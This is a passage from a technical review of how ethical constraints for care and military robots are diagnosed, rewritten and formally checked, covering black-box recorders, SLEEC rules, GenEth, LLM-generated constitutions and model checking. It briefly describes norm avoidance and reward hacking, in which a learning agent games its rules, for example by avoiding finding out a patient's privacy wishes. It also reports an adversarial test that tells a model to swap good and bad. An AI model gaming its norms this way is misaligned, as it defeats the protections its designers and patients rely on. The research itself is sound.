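The same researchers later took the idea of guilt in other directions. In a short note, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the approach to compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that care for children or elderly people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) reused the guilt formula to calculate empathy, which would help a robot choose between the recommendations of different ethical theories. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues) based a robot's decisions on cases drawn from such theories. No one appears to have published an implementation of the step from accumulated guilt to a proposed constraint.

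This weakens the 2009 claim but does not refute it. People can still diagnose a fault and write the revision themselves, and the operator can still read it before the next mission. But no experiment has shown that the adaptor can produce a useful revision for anyone to explain. The planned component would also have limited use, because Arkin and colleagues describe it as a source of new prohibitions. New prohibitions would not help a robot whose existing ones are too strict. They could limit the damage from an overly broad obligation, but would not change the obligation itself.

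An operator who criticises the robot usually knows what it should have done and why, but the adaptor loses this information because it only uses the criticism to increase a guilt value. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a design that keeps the information. A human "moral judge" tells the software agent which obligation it missed and which fact was the reason for it. In one example, the agent waits in front of a bridge while somebody drowns, and the judge responds that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent then checks whether it already has a rule connecting the drowning to the rescue. It does, so the fault lay in how it ranked that rule against others. If it had no such rule, the same feedback would have shown that one was missing.

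Designers can also make the robot's decisions easier to trace. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a robot that reminds people to take medication and draws on stored cases, each of which pairs a situation with an expert's judgement of a possible behaviour. If the robot nagged a patient who had good reason to refuse a pill, reviewers could trace the decision to the cases behind it and ask whether the expert's judgement was mistaken or just didn't fit the patient. With either design, somebody still has to notice the bad outcome, but the reviewer has a much better place to start than a total.

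### Keeping a record for the reviewers

Diagnosis also requires a record of what the robot sensed and decided. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the internal states of the ethical governor, so that investigators can find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. For a robot with explicit constraints, the record would include which constraints were active and which of their conditions the robot took to be true. With that information, reviewers could do the rerun described above.

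Winfield's group later built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. By default, the recorder might store movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten.

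The draft standard is less helpful for finding a faulty constraint. It has an optional field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, but manufacturers who use the field may still leave the reason blank. The robot's version number is also optional, and there is no field for the active constraint set. A recorder could therefore meet the standard and still leave reviewers unable to tell which rules the robot was following, which is a particular problem when people revise the rules often. Manufacturers could define the standard's spare fields to record the version of the constraint set and the names of the constraints that affected each decision.

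When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest data. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues noted that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. A care centre that reviewed its rules weekly could easily lose the record of Monday's lunch before the review. Staff would need to copy the data at the end of every shift, which would also mean storing camera images of patients for longer.

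Recording everything is a poor solution too. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), which covers robots built on a widely used software framework, warns that too much logging can slow a robot down, while too little can give an incomplete picture and raise false alarms. It describes a separate "Robotic Black Box" that stores messages in a searchable database. Engineers choose which types of message to store in advance, so they have to guess what a future reviewer will need. A sensible minimum is to record the conditions in the constraints, since without them nobody can reconstruct why a rule did or didn't apply.

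### A staged accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a February 2024 test of how much such a record helps. Volunteers acted out a story in which a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffles with a colleague, who falls and hurts his back. Later, while the worker is lifting boxes alone, the suit loses power and a box hits him in the face. Two investigators who didn't know the story interviewed the people involved and then examined the log, which held twelve measurements per second.

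The investigators identified the power failure with high confidence, because every measurement dropped to zero at the time of the accident. They were right, as the organisers had deliberately disconnected the power. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that the worker hadn't pushed his colleague, but an unplanned fault had stopped the log from recording the muscle sensors.

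Even the clear result, a row of zeros, could also have meant that the recorder had failed, so the authors recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is running. The investigators found parts of the data hard to understand and wanted a tool that could plot or replay it. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading, since they record only part of what happened.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one exercise whose lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework for such investigations. The suit also had no explicit ethical constraints, so the exercise shows only that a log can help people find a mechanical cause. That is probably easier than finding a badly worded rule, because a loss of power is obvious in the measurements, while a robot that follows a bad rule produces a normal log.

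For those faults, reviewers depend heavily on what people tell them, and people may keep quiet if they expect punishment. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out that aviation usually separates safety investigations from those that assign blame, so that staff can speak openly. The Georgia Tech design works against this openness because the operator who accepts responsibility for the mission by name is also one of the people whose criticism raises the robot's guilt. An operator who suspects that a constraint caused a death may hesitate to say so if the report could be used against them. Giving operators a confidential way to report faults, separate from any legal inquiry, would probably improve the evidence more than better weights in the guilt formula.

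## How is a new or revised constraint written?

Once reviewers have traced a bad outcome to a constraint, somebody has to write a better one. Neither a guilt total nor an accident log contains the new wording. Researchers have tried four ways of producing it:

| Method | Starting material | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Principles, and interviews about the setting | A worded rule with exceptions | The rule writers |
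| Induction | Example cases with a verdict on each | Numerical conditions for preferring one action to another | The ethicists who give the verdicts |
| Drafting by a language model | Photographs, and situations the model invents | Rules in ordinary language | The model drafts and people review |
| Tuning or norm learning | Expert opinions, or data on past decisions | New settings, or norms with reasons for suspending them | Whoever chooses the settings or the data |

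### Asking people

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out the process behind SLEEC rules. It has five stages:

1. Identify the principles that matter in the setting, such as dignity or privacy.
2. Match the principles with the things the robot can do, and write simple rules.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns.
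4. Find conflicts between these concerns and resolve them where possible.
5. Label the concerns, assess their impact and extend the simple rules with exceptions.

Principles alone don't determine the rules. For adult care, Townsend and colleagues derive two duties from dignity, to keep personal information confidential and to leave doors open so that people can move around. The rehabilitation robot closes the door for patients who want privacy, which also respects their dignity. Somebody has to decide whether privacy or freedom of movement matters more in a particular room. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle always involves judgement and may lead people to revise the principle. They consult stakeholders to make the rules more legitimate, but they don't assume consultation will produce agreement, since more discussion can also expose deeper disagreement. They present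 the process as a proof of concept.

De Sanctis and colleagues used this process to write the rehabilitation robot's rules, then revised them in the course of four expert interviews. The robot's first rule covers the start of a training session, including the greeting and the patient's privacy. Its last hedge clause originally dealt with physical discomfort. The first expert suggested changing that clause, and the third refined it to cover a specific conflict, in which a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. The robot should then ask before it acts. The third expert also proposed two extra rules for the patient's answer, which the fourth adjusted to avoid inconsistencies. The published version reads as follows:

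| Part of the rule | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The patient is ready | Greet the patient in their language and start |
| First hedge clause | The patient cares about privacy | Greet, close the door and start |
| Second hedge clause | The room is too warm | Ask permission to keep the door open |
| Third hedge clause | Permission was not asked | Do nothing |
| Extra rule, patient agrees | Permission asked, patient agrees | Greet and start |
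| Extra rule, patient refuses | Permission asked, room too warm, patient doesn't agree | Alert a nurse and close the door |

The idea behind the revision is good, because asking lets the patient choose between closing the door for privacy and leaving it open to reduce the risk of overheating.

The wording seems to contain a mistake. A response in a SLEEC rule applies only if the next condition in the chain is false. The condition after "ask permission" is "permission was not asked", so the robot asks only if it has already asked, and otherwise does nothing. Both extra rules require that the robot has asked, so the session would never start. The intended condition was presumably "permission was already asked", and deleting "not" produces the behaviour the paper describes. The same wording appears in the paper and in the project's *Replication Package*, although the robot's software may encode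 the condition differently.

The corrected rule still doesn't specify how the robot should treat silence. After the robot asks, the patient needs a few seconds to answer. If the software treats silence as "doesn't agree", the robot will alert a nurse and close the door immediately. The rule writers could avoid this by requiring an explicit refusal.

The experts generally rated the rules as correct and effective, and the last one suggested only minor changes. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which is long enough for a careful reading. However, the ratings are weak evidence that the rules suit patients, because none of the four experts was a nurse, a doctor or a patient. All four worked in fields related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC methods. The *Replication Package* adds that the team chose them partly because they were available and had worked with the team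 before.

For example, under a new rule that the first expert helped create, the robot encourages patients who complain of tiredness while exercising to continue, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. These patients have diabetes, and tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar, so a nurse would probably have asked for an exception.

The authors decided which suggestions to adopt, and changed the rules only when they all agreed. They didn't count the experts' votes. In the rule about sharing medical data, two experts thought the exception for missing consent protected the patient's autonomy, but the authors sided with another expert, who saw it as a legal requirement. This changed only the principle they attached to the rule, not what the robot does, but the same procedure could settle a dispute about behaviour.

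Other teams have drawn on a wider range of expertise. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* describes rules for a robot that helps people with mild motor and cognitive impairments prepare meals. The rules' writers were a computer scientist, an engineer and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also had legal expertise. According to the repository, they later corrected the rules after software checked them for conflicts. A lawyer or psychologist may notice things that a programmer would miss, though this group didn't include a patient or carer either.

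### Generalising from judged cases

Reviewers may agree that the robot did the wrong thing in a particular case without agreeing on a rule. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program for this situation. Ethicists describe example cases and state which of two actions was better in each, and the program searches for a principle that selects the better action in every case.

For each case, the ethicists identify the relevant duties and score how far each action satisfies or violates them. Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first two cases, the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. The scores below are listed in that order.

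| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Leave the driver in control |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Take control |

The program subtracts the worse action's scores from those of the better one. For the first case this gives $(0, 0, 2)$, so the two actions differ only in autonomy. GenEth begins with a principle that accepts every preference, including wrong ones, and raises the minimum difference it requires on each duty until it rejects the wrong answers. Write $\Delta$ for one action's score on a duty minus the other's. After one case, the principle is that an action is preferable if

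$$\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \geq -1.$$

This principle gives the wrong answer for the drifting driver. Taking control is better there, but its differences are $(0, 2, -2)$, and an autonomy difference of −2 is too low. When the ethicists add this case, the program learns a new principle:

$$(\Delta_{\text{lane}} \geq -1 \ \wedge\ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \geq -1)\ \vee\ \Delta_{\text{lane}} \geq 1.$$

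The part in brackets still protects the driver who changes lane to avoid an object. The last part lets the car take over when that improves lane keeping. The third case, a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, changes nothing because the principle already gives the right answer. The fourth, in which a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, makes the program add a third alternative. The program also revises the alternative that protects autonomy by adding a condition about imminent harm. A reviewer therefore has to reread the whole principle after each new case, whereas adding a prohibition to the ethical governor leaves the other constraints unchanged.

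This method suits after-action reflection because it needs cases and people's verdicts on them, which missions provide. Reviewers can trace each part of the principle back to the cases that support it. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to find a missing duty or use finer scores. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

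The principle can still be badly wrong in cases that nobody entered. The final version, learned from six cases, has five alternatives, one of which requires only $\Delta_{\text{lane}} \geq 1$. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back towards the pedestrian. Steering back is preferable under the lane alternative, but swerving is preferable under another alternative, which rewards preventing imminent harm, so the principle would treat the two actions as equally good. Adding this case would force the program to correct the fault, for instance by counting a gain in lane keeping only if it doesn't increase the danger to people. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

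In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, about 88%, and on every question a majority agreed with it. However, about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The result shows that other ethicists mostly shared the project's verdicts, but it is weaker evidence of how well the principles handle new cases.

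GenEth also chooses only between actions that people give it. In the rehabilitation centre, the third expert improved the door rule by suggesting asking instead of simply opening or closing the door. GenEth could have learned when asking is better than closing the door, but a person would first have had to think of asking.

### Letting a language model draft the rules

Language models can suggest new responses in ordinary language. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write "constitutions", which are lists of rules that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt. The model then judges whether an instruction to the robot would violate those rules.

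The Google DeepMind team began with photographs of homes and offices. Gemini proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as a rule that forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The most successful method of combining rules went through a long list and added a rule only if it was not already represented and created no ethical conflict.

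The process for amending rules is more relevant to revision, and works as follows:

1. The model invents a situation in which following an existing rule would be wrong.
2. It writes an amendment that handles the situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no more such situations.

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The model's amendment adds the idea of minimising harm.

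Given a rule to close the door for patients who want privacy, a model might well have generated the example of an overheated room. This could be an easy way to find objections before the robot encounters them. After a mission, reviewers could replace the invented situation in the first step with a real incident from the log. Sermanet and colleagues did not test this, so their results concern hypothetical faults generated by a model.

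They measured how often the model's judgement of an instruction matched people's. They also ran an adversarial version of the test, telling the model to swap good and bad while still obeying its constitution. A constitution that gives clear guidance should hold up better under this treatment. The following results show the effect of repeated amendment:

| Constitution | Amendment passes | Length in characters | Normal accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
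|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 0 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 32 generated rules | 5 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules | 0 | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules | 1 | 25,856 | 80.6% | 64.4% |
| 128 generated rules | 10 | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 0 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws | 10 | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |

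Five passes of amendment raised the average of the two scores for the set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution averaged 84.3%. But most of these gains came from the adversarial test. Under normal conditions, the model was only about four points more accurate with the best constitution than with none, and the question it answered without a constitution was slightly different. Newer models have long overtaken Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores are more useful for comparing constitutions than for judging what language models can do now.

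Amendment sometimes made the rules worse, so reviewers can't assume that a more nuanced rule is a better one. One pass lowered normal accuracy by five points for the set of 128 rules, and ten passes lowered both scores for Asimov's laws. The researchers suggest that general rules depend heavily on the model's own sense of right and wrong. This could explain the adversarial result for Asimov's laws, since a phrase like "minimise harm" leaves a lot open to interpretation.

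The most accurate constitution is too long for an operator to read before a shift. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, its 298,000 characters would take more than three hours. A different set of 32 rules, which the team generated from science fiction and amended twice, averaged 82.3% accuracy with 12,545 characters, or about eight minutes of reading. Losing two points of accuracy seems worthwhile for a text that people can read, at least under the 2009 claim.

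An operator can't work out what the robot will do from its constitution, even a short one. The governor's record includes a logical form alongside the description, but a constitution has only the words, and a neural network determines what they cover. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because of a rule protecting fragile items, which an operator would be unlikely to predict from reading the rule.

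Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review every constitution before use and have the final say. They also found that repeatedly amended rules become wordy and similar to each other, which makes that review harder. For now, such a model is probably more useful for suggesting difficult situations to people as they write the rule themselves. The nurses at the rehabilitation centre could read twenty invented problems with the door rule in a few minutes and discard the silly ones.

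### Changing the settings instead of the rules

Writing separate rules for every care home would take a lot of work. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* cites research suggesting that a self-driving car would need nearly 200 rules, in several different orders, to suit one locality. The paper's design leaves the rules fixed and adjusts the robot's "character", which consists of three settings: how much weight it gives to a resident's autonomy, how much weight it gives to their wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept.

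In the simulated example, a resident acknowledges a reminder to take medication but doesn't take it. One of the robot's two fixed rules requires it to tell a care worker. The robot could also log the missed dose or remind the resident again. It may break a rule if doing so fits its character and the stored expert opinions support it. The higher its autonomy setting, the less an action has to benefit the resident's autonomy for the robot to be allowed to break a rule.

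Raising the autonomy setting could therefore turn a robot that reports a missed dose into one that only logs it, even though the rule in its constraint set still requires a report. No one has added, removed or reworded a constraint, so this isn't a revision in the ordinary sense. A list of changed constraints would be empty, as it would after an update to the perception software. The operator could see that the setting had gone up, but not which residents would now miss a call from a care worker.

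The design keeps logs that are useful for explaining the robot's decisions. They record the stored cases behind a decision, the rules an action would violate, and the expected effects on autonomy and wellbeing. Engineers could compare the robot's decisions under the old and new settings and use the logs to explain each one that changes. They would have to make the same comparison after adding a case, because the stored opinions affect when the robot bends its rules. In the published system, those opinions came from one care practitioner with more than ten years' experience, so one person's judgement could change how robots behave in many homes without anyone editing their rules.

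### Learning norms from data

Other designs keep the norms readable but let the robot learn how to follow them. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a software agent learns by trial and error, supervised by advisors. The advisors use arguments from stakeholders, who may disagree, to decide whether a norm applies in a given situation. One reason can suspend a norm, and a further reason can restore it. Alcaraz trained the agents in simulated taxi environments and recorded their rewards and how often they violated norms.

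Writing all these reasons by hand is difficult, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. The result is a graph of reasons for and against, which reviewers could read. They would need to correct it, since a pattern in past decisions isn't necessarily a good reason. If staff at the rehabilitation centre had often left doors open in the afternoon because they were busy, the algorithm might extract "it is afternoon" as a reason to ignore a patient's wish for privacy.

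Correcting a norm in the graph wouldn't necessarily correct the robot's behaviour, because the agent acts on a policy it learned in training, which people can't read as they can the norms. The agent would probably have to train again before the correction took full effect, with the usual risk that retraining changes its behaviour in other situations.

Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms instead of following them as the designer intended. It resembles reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. One way to avoid a norm is to bring about the conditions that suspend it. The door rule could have a similar weakness. The robot closes the door only if it knows that the patient cares about privacy, so a learning robot rewarded for starting sessions quickly might learn to avoid finding out whether the patient does.

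Every new exception may give a robot that learns another condition to exploit. The ethical governor and the SLEEC software don't learn, so they won't exploit loopholes, but a learning planner working under them might. If any component that chooses the robot's actions can learn, rule writers should be careful with exceptions that the robot can trigger itself. An exception that depends on a nurse's written instruction would be safer than one that depends on what the robot asked.

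## How is a revised constraint set checked before use?

A revised constraint may look sensible on its own and still cause trouble in combination with the others. Before a robot uses a revised set, reviewers should look for four kinds of fault:

- a contradiction, where two constraints require incompatible actions in the same situation
- a dead rule, which can never apply
- a gap, where no constraint covers a situation that matters
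- a side effect, where the robot behaves differently in a situation the writers didn't mean to change

The rehabilitation robot's door rule is small enough to check by hand.

### Comparing the rule before and after

After their expert interviews, De Sanctis and colleagues added an exception to the door rule for when the room is too warm. A simplified version of the rule has three conditions: the patient is ready ($c_0$), the patient wants privacy ($c_1$) and the room is too warm ($c_2$). It leaves out the clause about whether the robot has already asked and the older clause about physical discomfort. Before the revision, the robot greets a ready patient and starts the session, closing the door if the patient wants privacy. The revision adds a hedge clause at the end that makes the robot ask permission to keep the door open if the room is too warm.

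| Ready ($c_0$) | Wants privacy ($c_1$) | Too warm ($c_2$) | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | None | None |
| Yes | No | No | Greet and start | Greet and start |
| Yes | No | Yes | Greet and start | Greet and start |
| Yes | Yes | No | Greet, close door, start | Greet, close door, start |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Greet, close door, start | Ask to keep door open |

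The top row stands for four combinations, so the table covers all eight. Write $R(s)$ for the robot's response in situation $s$ before the revision and $R'(s)$ for its response afterwards. The set of changed situations is

$$D = \{s : R(s) \neq R'(s)\} = \{c_0 \wedge c_1 \wedge c_2\}.$$

The robot behaves differently only when all three conditions hold, as the experts wanted. A reviewer who was happy with the old rule has only one new response to judge.

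This result depends on where the clause goes. A hedge clause applies only if every condition before it holds, so a clause at the end of the chain can affect very few situations. If the same clause came one place earlier, before the privacy clause, a patient who wants privacy in a comfortable room would exercise with the door open, because the robot would never reach the privacy clause. The robot would ask a pointless question of a patient in a warm room who doesn't care about privacy. The patient for whom the experts wrote the exception would still exercise behind a closed door in the heat.

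The table also shows a gap. Under both versions, a ready patient who doesn't care about privacy starts training in an overheated room, and if somebody has already closed the door, the robot leaves it closed. The rule's authors note elsewhere that exercising in such a room may be dangerous, so they would probably want to cover this patient too. Checking only $D$ would miss this problem, because the robot responds the same way before and after the revision.

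A different revision could have caused a contradiction. Suppose the writers had left the privacy clause alone and added a separate rule, "if the room is too warm, open the door". With all three conditions true, one rule would order the robot to close the door and the other would order it to open the door. The formal model that De Sanctis and colleagues built includes an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state, to catch this:

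$$\neg\,(\text{open door} \wedge \text{close door}).$$

Both versions of the simplified rule satisfy the invariant, since neither requires the robot to open the door. None of the nine published rules requires this either, so the invariant mainly protects against future revisions. People have to write an invariant for each pair of incompatible actions, because nothing else in the software specifies that a door can't be open and closed at once.

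The researchers' tools also search for dead rules and conflicting instructions, but they could easily miss the stray "not" in the published door rule, which makes the robot ask permission only if it has already asked. On the real robot, "permission asked" can become true only when the robot asks. If the model treats it as an outside input, however, a test can set it to true, and the clauses that depend on it appear to work.

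### Several ways to remove a rule

Deleting a constraint may have no effect if other constraints still imply it. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example with three rules for a robot that helps people dress:

- **Open:** if someone asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.
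- **Signal:** if someone asks the robot to open the curtains, it signals that it will, unless the user is underdressed.
- **Follow through:** after the signal, it opens the curtains within 20 minutes.

If the robot's owners no longer want it to open curtains on request and delete only "open", the robot will still open them because the other two rules together require it. The owners must also delete "signal" or "follow through". If they delete "signal", the robot could still open the curtains when something else triggers the signal. If they delete "follow through", it might signal that it will open the curtains and then not do it.

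Logicians have studied the same problem for beliefs. The AGM theory (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson) describes how to give up a belief that other beliefs imply while losing as little else as possible. *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) extends the theory to rules by replacing single statements with pairs of statements. Such theories rule out some careless ways of removing a rule but usually leave several acceptable ones, so people still have to choose among them.

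One way to choose is to prefer the smallest change, which requires a way to measure size. *Governing Governance* (2017), which concerns formal rule systems for software agents, counts changes in the rules' consequences instead of the number of rules edited. In its case study, creating and deleting rules changed the consequences less than modifying existing ones. This measure makes sense for the door rule, where the same clause changes one situation if it is placed correctly and two if it is misplaced. A count alone isn't enough, though, because a change to one situation in which a patient might collapse matters more than a different greeting in many situations.

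*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) defines a relaxation as a revision that enlarges the set of allowed behaviours and a strengthening as one that shrinks it. Reviewers should mostly look for newly permitted harm after a relaxation and for useful things the robot can no longer do after a strengthening. The door revision is neither, because the robot must now ask in cases where it previously had to close the door, so reviewers should look for both problems.

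To stop the ethical governor from permitting a certain kind of attack, people can delete the obligation that authorizes it, switch off that obligation's active flag, or add a prohibition that blocks the attack. All three have the same effect on the next mission, but if someone later removes the prohibition for an unrelated reason, the old obligation takes effect again.

Another choice is whether removing a norm also removes its past effects. In law, annulment removes them, while abrogation leaves at least some in place. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, added time to a logic of rules with exceptions because belief revision methods had trouble with this distinction. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later found that these methods can capture significant aspects of both operations, under some restrictions.

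The distinction between abrogation and annulment matters for any robot that stores the results of its old rules. Suppose the rehabilitation centre rewrites its rule on sharing medical data because patients misunderstood the old consent form. If the revision works like an abrogation, the robot keeps the old consents and continues to share those patients' data, whereas if it works like an annulment, the robot discards them and asks again. The new rule could have the same wording in both cases, so its writers should state separately what happens to stored consents.

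### Searching for conflicts automatically

Rules are hard to check by hand when they have deadlines and interact with each other. Feng and colleagues developed a method that translates SLEEC rules into formal logic and uses a solver, a program that searches for a situation satisfying a set of logical conditions. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved editor built around this method.

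Write $L(R)$ for all the sequences of events that obey the rule set $R$. The tool performs five checks:

| Problem | Formal test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No sequence in $L(R)$ triggers the rule | After a request, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes but must not open them for 40 |
| Situational conflict | In some situation that triggers the rule, every continuation breaks a rule | A smoke alarm requires an emergency call, but a person on the floor hasn't agreed to one |
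| Redundancy | Removing the rule leaves $L(R)$ unchanged | The "open" rule for the curtains |
| Restrictiveness | $L(R)$ contains no sequence with a desired behaviour | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but its rules make it leave within 25 |
| Insufficiency | $L(R)$ contains a sequence with an unwanted behaviour | A session starts in an overheated room although the robot obeys the door rule |

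The last example applies the test to the rehabilitation robot, and the others come from the two papers. Redundancy is often harmless at first, but it can hide the effect of a later revision. If someone relaxed the deadline in "follow through" from 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute deadline in the "open" rule would no longer be redundant.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a forest-protection system and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and other specialists had written the rules and reviewed them together by hand. The software still found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundant rules and 2 cases of restrictiveness. It also flagged 38 genuine gaps, at least one in every system, and 6 that the specialists dismissed as spurious. Checking each system took less than a minute.

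This is good evidence that careful reading isn't enough. Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measurements available to the system, so people could easily overlook it. The specialists co-authored the paper, which may have made them more favourable towards the method, although they did not develop it.

When the specialists fixed the problems, 60% of their changes added a rule and only 10% deleted one. Fixing a set therefore tends to make it longer, and each fix could cause new conflicts. Reviewers should repeat all the checks after the last fix.

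A rule set can still have problems when the check reports none. The method finds a situational conflict only when a rule applies while its response is already blocked, so it misses what the researchers call transitive conflicts, in which no response is blocked in this way. It also finds a gap only if somebody has described the unwanted behaviour. At the rehabilitation centre, someone would have to enter "a session starts in a room that is too warm" as a concern before the tool could show that the rules allow it.

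People also have to understand the results. An earlier version of the tool overwhelmed users by showing every measurement at every moment of a conflict. Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant measurements and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved problems faster with it, taking on average about 43% less time for conflicts and 52% less for gaps. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, and the new editor's auto-completion explains part of the gain. For gaps, the tool also lists rules that might need editing, but the participants found the list less useful when it was long.

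None of the five checks compares a set with its previous version, so a side effect that causes no conflict could go unnoticed. The same solver could probably make this comparison. For each rule in either version, it could search for a sequence that breaks that rule but obeys the other version. For the door rule, it would find the case of the patient who wants privacy in a warm room. Reviewers could then check whether they meant to change the robot's behavior in that case.

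### Proving a property for every run

The software that applies the rules can also contain mistakes. Model checking can find them by exploring every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, to see whether a stated property always holds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to a "consequence engine", which plays a similar role to the ethical governor. The engine simulates the outcome of each available action and keeps the actions least harmful to humans. If several remain, it keeps those least harmful to the robot.

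In one study, researchers placed a simulated robot and two simulated people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could rescue people by getting in their way. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its destination, but they could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot detects a person in danger and has a safe path to them, that person doesn't fall.

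A second tool calculated that one person never fell into the hole, while the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's ordinary movement software caused these falls. It always moved the robot first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its destination, which left the second person on the other side of the hole. The ethical component worked as intended, so a reviewer who rewrote its priorities in response to the falls would have changed the wrong component.

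The researchers also checked the engine on its own, with four abstract actions and every combination of four possible harms for each action, or $(2^4)^4 = 65{,}536$ cases. They proved that the engine selects an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same.

The proof takes the engine's predictions and priorities as given. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine can make a fatal choice without violating the proven property. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can reach a situation where all the remaining options are bad. In earlier experiments with small physical robots as both rescuer and "humans", the rescuer saved a single "human" every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in only about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference between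 these results and their own model's figures mainly to the model's cruder grid world. Probabilities from such a model are therefore a poor guide to a real robot's behavior.

Model checking is still useful for revisions because engineers can keep a list of properties and recheck them all after each change. For an armed robot, one property might be that it never has permission to fire while the operator's stop command is active. Checking this property would have exposed the flaw in the published override logic for the ethical governor, in which the stop command can turn into permission to fire. The check would have covered only four combinations of the two signals.

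Sometimes a revision is supposed to make an old property false. For example, "A patient who wants privacy always exercises behind a closed door" was true of the simplified door rule before the revision and is false now. Engineers then need to update the list of properties, and someone other than the author of the revision should approve the update, because the author could otherwise remove an inconvenient property to make the check pass.

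### Testing the software that applies the rules

De Sanctis and colleagues tested SLEEC@run.time but did not prove its behaviour. It passed 750 cases that used random values for the conditions in the rules. They ran the test on a small wheeled robot with simulated perception, with the enforcement software on a separate computer connected over a wireless network.

The response arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. A patient waiting for a greeting wouldn't notice a delay that short. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and communication and other processing accounted for the rest.

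Since revisions tend to add rules, the researchers also measured how the delay grows. They generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default and each hedge clause as one, and ran 50 cases on each. The time $T$ needed to evaluate a set with $n$ clauses grew almost quadratically:

$$T \propto n^{2.07}.$$

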